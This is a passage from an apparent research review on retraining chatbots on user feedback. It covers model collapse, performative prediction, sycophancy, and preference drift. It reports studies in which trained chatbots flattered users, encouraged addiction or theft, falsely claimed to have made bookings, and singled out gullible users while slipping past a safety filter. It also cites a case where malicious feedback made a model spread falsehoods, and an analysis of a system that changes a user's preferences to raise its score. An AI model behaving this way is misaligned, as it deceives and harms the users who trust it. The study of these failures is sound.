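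Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model, by training each version on text generated by the previous one. When they used none of the original data, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. Performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

Researchers disagree about how serious a danger collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams, for example, disagreed about a graph in which a model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising.

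Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most pessimistic predictions come from experiments that discard all earlier data after each round, whereas on the internet new text accumulates beside the old. Earlier work they review found that error grows without limit when synthetic text replaces real text, but not when the two accumulate together. If the simplest model of collapse is right, they estimate, developers could train trillions of models before total collapse became noticeable. They expect some rare material to disappear, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

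*Context Collapse* (2026), however, describes a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. Some of the conflict with more optimistic results again comes from how collapse is defined, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

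The origin of synthetic text may matter more than its quantity. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In most of the cases it covers, a model collapses only if some chain of training connects it to a model with no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if that text comes from a model with a stable source. This agrees with Hardt's result that the stable signal can be small.

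Both lines of research treat human text as *reference data*, meaning data from outside the loop, but the people who write it may have formed their views in conversation with a chatbot. If 30% of the training text is human and half of that repeats what chatbots told the people who wrote it, only 15% comes from outside the loop. By Hardt's formula, the error then takes more than four rounds to halve instead of about two. A filter that removes machine-written text would leave the repeated half in, because people wrote it. Even if the model converges on human text, it may not become more accurate, because human text contains mistakes.

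### Extending the theory

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires a loss that is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this requirement by comparing models by their predictions rather than their parameters. Common losses, such as squared error, are bowl-shaped in the predictions even when they aren't in the parameters. However, the result requires a stricter limit on how the data react to the model. No model may induce kinds of data that another model would never induce, and the data's response to a change in predictions must be small by a more demanding measure.

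Data from outside the loop make convergence easier. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, prove that if at least half the data in every round come from a source that doesn't respond to the model, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. If the outside source changes over time, however, the stable model changes too, and retraining has to keep tracking it.

Beyond the threshold, stable models may exist but be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists don't expect a fast general method for that problem. The feedback in Hardt's model has a much simpler form, so his model avoids this difficulty.

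Farina and Perdomo avoid it differently, by letting developers choose at random among several models. They use algorithms from online learning, which guarantee that a series of decisions does nearly as well on average as the best single decision in hindsight, whatever data arrive. One such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. In the example where forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, the forecast then moves toward one half, the optimum. In general, a random choice among all the models so far becomes stable, however people react. For chatbots, keeping old data and running several versions could therefore stop retraining from swinging back and forth.

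The basic theory also assumes the population has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first they had seen. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier extension by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which each round's data blend the previous round's data with the response to the current model. This slows the response but leaves the stable models the same, because the data stop changing once they match the response to the current model.

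A user who has become certain of a falsehood may never change back, even if the chatbot improves. Farina and Perdomo let the data depend in any way on the entire history of models, so their result covers such users. But it guarantees only that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that actually arose. If early models misled people, later models can satisfy this guarantee by predicting misled people well.

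### Applying the theory to chatbots

The theory's terms have approximate counterparts in a chatbot's retraining.

| Term | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Model (θ) | The chatbot and the separate model that predicts users' ratings |
| Induced data, D(θ) | Prompts, ratings and published text from people the chatbot has influenced |
| Loss | Error in predicting the next word or the user's rating |
| Sensitivity (ε) | How much those prompts, ratings and texts change when the chatbot changes |
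| Stable signal (f\*) | What users would write or reward whatever earlier chatbots had been like |

According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), researchers increasingly collect training signals from conversations after deployment. The paper's method learns directly from users' messages, combined with each user's longer history. A user's changing beliefs can therefore enter the training data even if she never clicks a feedback button.

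None of these papers estimates ε for a chatbot, so we can't yet tell from them which side of the threshold a real product is on. The assumptions of convexity and no memory also don't hold for chatbots, and the extensions only partly fix this.

The theory also differs from practice in that Hardt's platform only predicts watch time, whereas chatbot developers adjust the chatbot to earn higher ratings as well. If a chatbot stops contradicting users, it no longer receives ratings for contradicting them. Its developer could then lose the data needed to discover that users would have valued a correction, much as the bus company lost its passengers. Hardt's proof and the work on neural networks both assume that such gaps in the data never occur. Real retraining is also less automatic than the theory's, because developers can test alternative replies and they change models for reasons unrelated to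 user data.

### If what users consistently reward is agreement

Hardt's proof requires f\* to be independent of the model, but not to be true or good. In his video example, f\* is quality because he chose a case in which people watch good videos for longer. If the stable part of chatbot users' feedback is a liking for agreement, his result suggests that retraining converges on agreement, whether or not the users are right. Hardt does not draw this conclusion, and no experiment has confirmed it over many rounds.

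Suppose that, without the chatbot's influence, users' ratings would give agreement a weight of 0.15 and accuracy a weight of 0.05. When a user is mistaken, a reply can agree with her (+1 for agreement, −1 for accuracy) or correct her (the reverse). The stable part of the rating is then 0.10 for agreeing and −0.10 for correcting. With feedback of 0.7 and no penalty, the predicted ratings settle at 0.33 and −0.33, so retraining more than triples the advantage of agreeing. If the two weights were swapped, retraining would increase the advantage of correcting her by the same amount. Feedback of equal strength amplifies users' underlying preference without changing which reply they prefer.

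Weak feedback leads to the truth in the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues only because they assume that everyone's observations are unbiased, which makes the truth the stable signal. If all the observations had the same bias, weak feedback would lead the population to the biased value just as reliably.

How far the inference applies depends on what users like. The ratings in Cheng and colleagues' study are consistent with users liking agreement, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the default. If that preference is typical, retraining would settle on moderate flattery and could reduce flattery that was excessive to begin with. The inference also assumes that users' preferences stay fixed as chatbots change, and that training on ratings teaches a model to agree. There is separate evidence on each assumption.

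Accuracy can be part of the stable signal when users can check the answer. A programmer whose code crashes has a reason to give the reply a low rating, however pleasant it was. The woman asking about the flu shot will probably never find out from her own experience whether the chatbot overstated a risk of ten in a million. If the inference is right, retraining on user feedback should improve accuracy more in programming than in conversations like hers.

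## Training on users' ratings: what the model learns

Retraining on user feedback can converge on agreeing with users only if training on their ratings teaches a model to agree. Suppose the woman with doubts about the flu shot taps the heart under a reply that took her side. Her tap becomes one of a great many training labels, and nobody at the company needs to read the conversation or check the reply. The tap's effect on the model depends on what it has in common with the other labels.

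### From a tap to a training signal

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe each step of training Meta's general chatbot on users' ratings. They first turn conversations into examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 if the user gave the reply a heart or 0 if not. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they add examples with hearts until these make up a tenth of a million-example dataset.

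They then train a *reward model* to predict the chance that a reply will get a heart. It can score replies that no user has seen. Finally, the chatbot writes four candidate replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model.

Most of the zero labels come from users who didn't rate the reply. If a user reads an accurate reply, finds it useful and closes the app without rating it, that reply gets the same label as one they hated.

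When a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, developers usually fit the rewards so that

reward of A − reward of B = log(share who chose A / share who chose B)

If 55% of people choose A, the difference is log(55/45), or about 0.20.

Return visits are harder to use because they depend on the whole conversation and on much else in the person's life. Han and colleagues used return visits to decide which reactions to train on. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher.

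Unlike users, paid annotators usually rate replies to somebody else's question. People tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. An annotator may not share the misconception behind a question, but the person who asked it always does. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions, though they have not tested this.

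### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies from the public dataset HH-RLHF, where crowd workers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the workers chose. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

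Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This may be partly because it scores full answers higher than curt ones, since corrections that explained the mistake usually won. But even these lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing replies were unusually strong, though, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

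Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked the same question of two newer datasets and also checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
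| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But the website's users, whose votes most resemble user feedback, favoured agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong. Their preference also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the crowd workers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

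### How a slight preference grows

Optimisation can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects her, and that the original chatbot agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time. Standard training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus the penalty for drifting from the original. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all corrections another, the solution is

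new odds of agreeing = old odds × (55/45)ᵏ

Here *k*, the optimisation pressure, is how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would agree with a mistaken user.

| Pressure (k) | If 55% of raters prefer agreement | If 45% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

The trained model does not reproduce the raters' 55 to 45 split, because training maximizes the score. Sampling several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one can have an even more abrupt effect, since only the ranking matters. In this example, an agreeing reply is chosen whenever the chatbot writes one, which happens 59% of the time with four attempts and 97% with sixteen. These percentages would be the same if only 50.1% of raters preferred agreement.

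Real replies vary in many other ways, so the rewards for agreeing replies and corrections overlap. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, optimisation increases agreement with false claims if such agreement is overrepresented among highly rewarded replies. With light optimisation, this happens if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. With heavy optimisation, the few highest-rewarded replies matter most, so a handful of excellent flattering answers can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. Optimisation cannot amplify agreement with a particular falsehood if the model never agrees with it to begin with.

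The reward may not favour agreement even when most raters prefer it in most comparisons, because a few kinds of flattery that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. If agreeing replies won 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds of agreement winning would be slightly negative, and corrections would get the higher average reward.

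Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 correct ones, then scored them with the models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Optimisation therefore pushed replies toward the truth on most of these questions, but these questions had known answers, which many personal or political questions do not.

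Amplification also occurs in actual training, but it can be slow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and gave the judge instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and 3 points after 1,000. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. An AI judge can therefore introduce the same bias as human raters if its instructions equate kindness with agreement.

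But ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the scores in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose most in a later stage, which trained the models on tasks with checkable answers.

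These results come from small models, and larger chatbots wrote many of the example answers. Those chatbots had already gone through preference training, so raters' tastes may have reached the small models indirectly. The study also covers only one pass through training on fixed datasets, so it cannot show what happens when a company keeps retraining a product on its users' reactions.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

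So far, the chatbot has treated all mistaken users alike. It could earn higher ratings by working out who rewards agreement and agreeing only with them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users, because the same experiment on real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, in four settings:

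- In therapy chats, users describe a temptation such as gambling or drugs and give high ratings for encouragement.
- In booking chats, the chatbot's booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and users give low ratings if they hear about it.
- In advice chats, users are unsure whether to try something harmful. If they try it, they have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
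- In political chats, users' questions reveal their opinions, and they like agreement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which, unlike many other methods, doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until ratings levelled off.

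Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged addiction, violence and theft. When a pharmacist considered selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot called the plan "clever". The booking chatbot falsely claimed to have made bookings, and the advice chatbot left out risks. The political chatbot, which had often agreed with users from the start, came to endorse even extreme views.

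In these runs every user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues added users who gave higher ratings to sound advice. The chatbot saw notes on each user, supposedly from earlier chats, which called the users who rewarded bad replies gullible or dependent and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad replies, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to the rest.

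The chatbot could learn whom to target even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of users who rewarded harmful behaviour and users who didn't, the notes differed only in saying that the first group liked red and the second liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, nothing distinguished the users at first, so the chatbot had to judge from their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and 20% of conversations with users who didn't. A chatbot that guesses wrong can therefore harm people whose own ratings would have discouraged the behaviour.

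The researchers tried two safeguards, one of which was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This barely reduced the harm in therapy chats, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained chatbot's scores on these tests were no different from the original model's.

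The other safeguard was a filter, in which GPT-4o mini reviewed conversations and removed those it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but the therapy and political chatbots still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. The booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had trouble recognising this, although the researchers had told it to look for hidden errors.

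### Would real users produce the same result?

Williams and colleagues got similar results with three sizes of another model, Gemma-2. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human annotators' feedback taught models to mislead those annotators about factual and coding questions. No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2% result with real users.

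Annotators should be harder to target individually than users, because the model usually has no information about them, while a user's messages and stored profile are part of the prompt. If a chatbot's notes suggest that a user likes to have her vaccine doubts confirmed, it could learn to confirm them while still correcting other users.

But the simulation made this kind of learning easy. In three of the four settings, the rater was a copy of the chatbot's starting model, so the chatbot may have learned tricks that work on Llama and not on people. The researchers also trained the chatbot mainly to get high user ratings, whereas companies combine ratings with other goals. And they could rank every conversation, while real users rarely react. If a vulnerable 2% of users gave hearts at the average rate for Meta's chatbot, a million messages would include only about 20 hearts from them. A billion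 messages would include about 20,000, which might be enough to learn from. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters even if only a few people rate this way, but they do not estimate how many do.

A few raters could also change what the model tells other users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread incorrect information.

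### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a real product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

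OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that ChatGPT's training combines many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT‑4o update included a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

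The company called this an early assessment. Neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences, the same kind of reaction that the new signal had trained the model to get.

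OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. In its first account, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that people tire of, but it would not discourage errors they never discover.

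### What companies have disclosed since

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of continual training on user data. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team uses conversations with the new model to train the next one. The stated goal of this commercial retraining loop is engagement. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

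Because users' reactions are noisy, this system's main reward comes from trained annotators. These annotators rank replies by how engaging they are, so paying raters does not in itself direct training toward accuracy. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict five user signals but kept only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user sends another message within ten minutes. They use these to help select replies for the chatbot to imitate, and describe reinforcement learning on user signals as an open research question.

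In a live test on Meta's general chatbot, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to increase the number of hearts users gave. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and varied the weight on predicted hearts. A weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7%, and 0.3 increased them by 28%. The replies became more positive and bubbly, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell, with helpfulness falling further at the higher weight. When optimized too strongly for hearts, the model kept ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which may be why the model associated goodbyes with reward.

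This result is milder than the one with simulated users, perhaps because the other two rewards limited the effect. It also shows only what people reacted to. More hearts and longer chats don't show whether users' beliefs became more accurate.

Other companies have disclosed less. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but so few companies describe their training that it is hard to say whether such cases were rarer on platforms that didn't train on user feedback.

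### What users know that annotators don't

User feedback also has advantages. Han and colleagues argue that annotators apply priorities chosen by researchers, which may differ from users' priorities. A user knows what she meant by her question and may find out whether the recipe or code she was given worked, while an annotator reading it often has to guess. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

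Developers can also learn what to look for from user feedback on a live product. Nie and colleagues revised their questions for annotators in response to such feedback. They kept two questions throughout, on refusing harmless requests and repeating stock phrases, because these were the most frequent faults. An annotator judging a single reply could easily miss a phrase that regular users see every day.

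Past reactions can predict future ones well. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the hearts that the reward model predicted correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. Han and colleagues recommend using such predictions to block releases that users would dislike, but only alongside separate checks on factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety, because hearts mainly reflect a positive tone.

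User feedback helped expose the problem with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI monitored this feedback and other signals in the two days after the release before deciding that the model was misbehaving. A small trial before the release had given favorable results, so the usefulness of feedback depends on how a company collects and interprets it.

What the model learns also depends on when users rate it. In the booking experiment, the simulated users rated the chatbot before they could discover that they had no ticket. If they had rated it at the airport, their ratings would have reflected the lie.

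## When users' preferences drift toward the model

Hardt's proof that retraining settles on a stable signal assumes that part of users' feedback would be the same whatever earlier chatbots had been like. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to like its manner because she is used to it. Her ratings will then reward what the model already does, and the part of her feedback that should keep retraining stable will change with the model.

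Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study this possibility mathematically. Earlier work on training with users' picks mostly kept preferences fixed, but theirs lets them change. Their analysis deals only with how much users like outputs, whereas the lock-in theorem of Qiu and colleagues deals with estimates of a fact.

### Picks change the model, and the model changes preferences

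Each output has a list of numbers that might describe features such as a reply's tone or a picture's subject. A second list of the same length describes the preferences of the user population as a whole. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the *match* between an output and users' preferences, which ranges from −1 to 1.

In every round, users see several candidate outputs and pick one. The chance that they pick a given candidate is proportional to e^(sharpness × match). At a sharpness of zero they choose at random, and at a high sharpness they nearly always take the best match. Two updates follow:

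next share of an output = reference fraction × its share of the reference data + synthetic fraction × its share of users' picks

next preferences = (1 − drift rate) × current preferences + drift rate × average features of the new model's outputs

In the first update, the company retrains the model on a mix of users' picks and reference data, and the new model reproduces that mix exactly. In the second, users' preferences move toward the new model's output by a fraction called the drift rate. At a rate of 0, preferences stay fixed, and at a rate of 1, they match the latest model immediately.

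### How a lead of 55 to 45 grows

Suppose a chatbot gives only two kinds of reply, plain and chatty. Their features are perpendicular, so liking one adds nothing to the appeal of the other. At the start, 55% of replies are plain, and users' preferences are 0.55 for plain and 0.45 for chatty. Sharpness is 2, users choose among a great many candidates, the drift rate is 1, and the company trains only on users' picks.

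With many candidates, picking multiplies the odds of a plain reply by e^(sharpness × difference in match). In the first round this is e^(2 × 0.10), or 1.22. The odds start at 0.55/0.45, also 1.22, and rise to 1.49, which gives plain replies a 60% share. Preferences then become 0.60 and 0.40, which doubles the difference in match and raises the next multiplier to about 1.5.

| Round | Plain replies if preferences drift | Plain replies if preferences stay fixed |
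|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% |
| 3 | 83% | 69% |
| 4 | 95% | 73% |

Plain replies become nearly universal in both columns, because repeated picking compounds even a mild fixed preference. With fixed preferences, though, they would need 14 rounds to reach 95%.

Drift can also change which kind of reply becomes dominant. If preferences are fixed, the kind users prefer eventually dominates, even if it starts out rare. But suppose users have the same mild preference for plain replies, and only 30% of the chatbot's replies are plain. The first round of picks raises this to 34%. Users' preferences then shift toward the model's mostly chatty output, and the share of chatty replies starts to grow. After four rounds, 98% of replies are chatty, and users now strongly prefer them.

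### Many end states or one

Wei and colleagues prove that when a company trains only on users' picks, the model can end up producing any one output and nothing else, with users' preferences matching it exactly. Each of these end states is a fixed point, and it is attracting as long as no other output has the same features. An early lead can therefore decide the outcome. The proof guarantees this only for starting points close to the end state. For the two kinds of reply, it would apply only once more than 87.5% of replies were plain and preferences were nearly as one-sided, although the calculation above shows that 55% is enough.

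The exception for identical features matters for false beliefs. Suppose two replies about the flu shot are equally warm, clear and reassuring, but one gives the right rate of severe reactions and the other gives a wrong one. If users can't tell which rate is right, they can't respond to accuracy, and both replies match their preferences equally well. Their choices then leave the ratio between the two replies unchanged, so selection by users would neither favour the error nor remove it.

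Wei and colleagues prove that if the reference fraction is large enough, the model and its users approach the same end state from any start. In their equations for the two kinds of reply, the threshold is one half, assuming the reference data is split evenly between plain and chatty. With a reference fraction of 20%, whichever kind leads early ends up as 88% of replies. At 40%, it settles at 71%. Above 50%, replies end up evenly split whichever kind led at the start.

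The theorem requires far more reference data because it has to cover the worst case for any set of outputs. At a sharpness of 2, it guarantees a single end state only if reference data make up over 99.99% of the training set. That threshold is too strict for a company to use in deciding how much reference data it needs.

### Real image and text models, simulated users

Wei and colleagues retrained real models to see whether imperfect ones behave like the equations. A formula picked the outputs using a list of simulated preferences and another program's judgment of what each output contained, so the experiment did not measure any human preferences.

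Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. In each round an image generator made 10,000 pictures, the formula selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on the selection. When the simulated users started out liking only aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate the output when the users started out liking only cats. When 90% of each training set was real pictures, all ten classes kept roughly equal shares, whichever of the two classes the users liked at first. When half was real pictures, aeroplanes settled at about half the output.

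The researchers repeated the experiment on text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and AG News, a collection of news items in four categories. Simulated users who liked sport pushed sports stories above 90% of the output by the tenth round. The text model followed the theory less closely. Each category's share of the output fluctuated from round to round, and the model did not reproduce an equal mix of categories even when all its training data had one.

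These runs are better evidence about picking than about drift. The drift rate was only 1% per round, so after 20 rounds the original preferences still had 82% of the weight. The simulated users began by preferring only aeroplanes, and aeroplanes would have taken over in much the same way if those preferences had stayed fixed. When Wei and colleagues raised the drift rate to 30%, aeroplanes took over more slowly. The first models made all ten kinds of picture, so preferences moved toward that mixture, then back toward aeroplanes as their share grew.

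Drift therefore speeds up a takeover only if the model is at least as one-sided as its users, as in the example of plain and chatty replies. If users are much more one-sided than the model, drift weakens their preferences at first.

### Do people's preferences move?

The equation for drift is an assumption about people, which Wei and colleagues support with studies such as a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. In that experiment, writing with a biased AI assistant shifted people's opinions on the topic, but this doesn't show that people come to prefer the kind of reply a chatbot gives. Familiarity can also move preferences away from the model, since users may tire of a chatbot's stock phrases.

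The closest evidence concerns whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned participants to 28 days of personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with AI, and asked them before and afterwards whom they would prefer to discuss personal issues with. After adjusting for initial preferences, the odds of preferring AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group, and about twice as high in the open-ended group, as in the non-personal group. Ibrahim and colleagues saw a similar shift among users of their sycophantic chatbot. Neither result shows that people came to prefer a particular style of answer.

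*PRISM-X* (2026) found evidence against rapid drift. It followed up with 530 people who had written instructions for an ideal AI model in 2023, showed them their own words about 22 months later, and asked whether these still represented their preferences. Although chatbots had changed a great deal in the meantime, 92% agreed or strongly agreed. But people may keep a principle such as "be honest and friendly" while their idea of a friendly reply changes.

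People may also be too ready to endorse an answer when told it is their own. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI replies, and the researchers sometimes swapped the chosen reply for the rejected one. Some participants then gave reasons for preferring the reply they had rejected. Others did not report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, as if they had kept part of their original judgment. The answers in *PRISM-X* were the participants' own, but agreeing with them afterwards is weaker evidence than writing the same thing again unprompted.

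### Changing the ratings without changing what people value

Ratings can also shift while the values behind them stay the same. Training on human feedback relies on an assumed formula for how people turn their values into choices, and if the formula is wrong, the model learns the wrong values. Researchers usually look for a better formula, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to choose the way the formula assumes.

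Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal. Then they compared pairs of short routes. People can judge a route by the points it earns or by its *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. The two measures can give different rankings. For instance, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

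The researchers tried three ways of steering people toward one of these standards:

- Displaying each route's points or regret beside it significantly moved choices toward the displayed measure. About 40 people took part in each condition.
- Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked, with ten people per condition. When participants moved on to an unfamiliar game, only the training on points still had a significant effect. Untrained people already judged largely by the quality of decisions, which left less room for the other training to show an effect.
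- Changing "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly toward points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. These groups had nine people each.

Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the game's goals were the same in every condition, but people applied them differently when choosing. A company that redesigned its feedback buttons and saw its ratings change could easily mistake this for a change in what its users want.

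The experiments show that researchers who set out to influence raters can easily do so in a small artificial task. They don't test the drift equation's assumption that repeated exposure to a chatbot has the same effect.

### Whose preferences should count?

If preferences drift, it is unclear how to judge the result. In the case where chatty replies won although users had mildly preferred plain ones, the all-chatty chatbot has a match of 0.45 with users' original preferences, while an all-plain one would have 0.55. By users' final preferences, the all-chatty chatbot has a perfect match of 1. Its developers would see ratings rise throughout.

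*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in general. A reward function scores an AI system's actions by how much a person likes them. Standard methods assume that each person's reward function is fixed. The paper instead lets it depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. He scores a round at −100 if he sees them and 10 if he doesn't. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores a round at 100 if he sees them and −100 if he doesn't. Over two rounds, showing them earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three rounds, showing them earns 100, and leaving him alone earns only 30. A system that maximises Bob's total score, using the preferences he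 has in each round, will therefore convert him if it plans over three or more rounds.

This complicates OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Planning further ahead can discourage clickbait, because disappointed users eventually lower their ratings. But it also gives a system time to make up for any satisfaction lost while changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. A system that maximises the person's total satisfaction over time will change them if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person can be better satisfied on average.

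Judging the system by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the same rule would keep him one, and even pull him back if he began to change his mind. Collecting new ratings might not help, because he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

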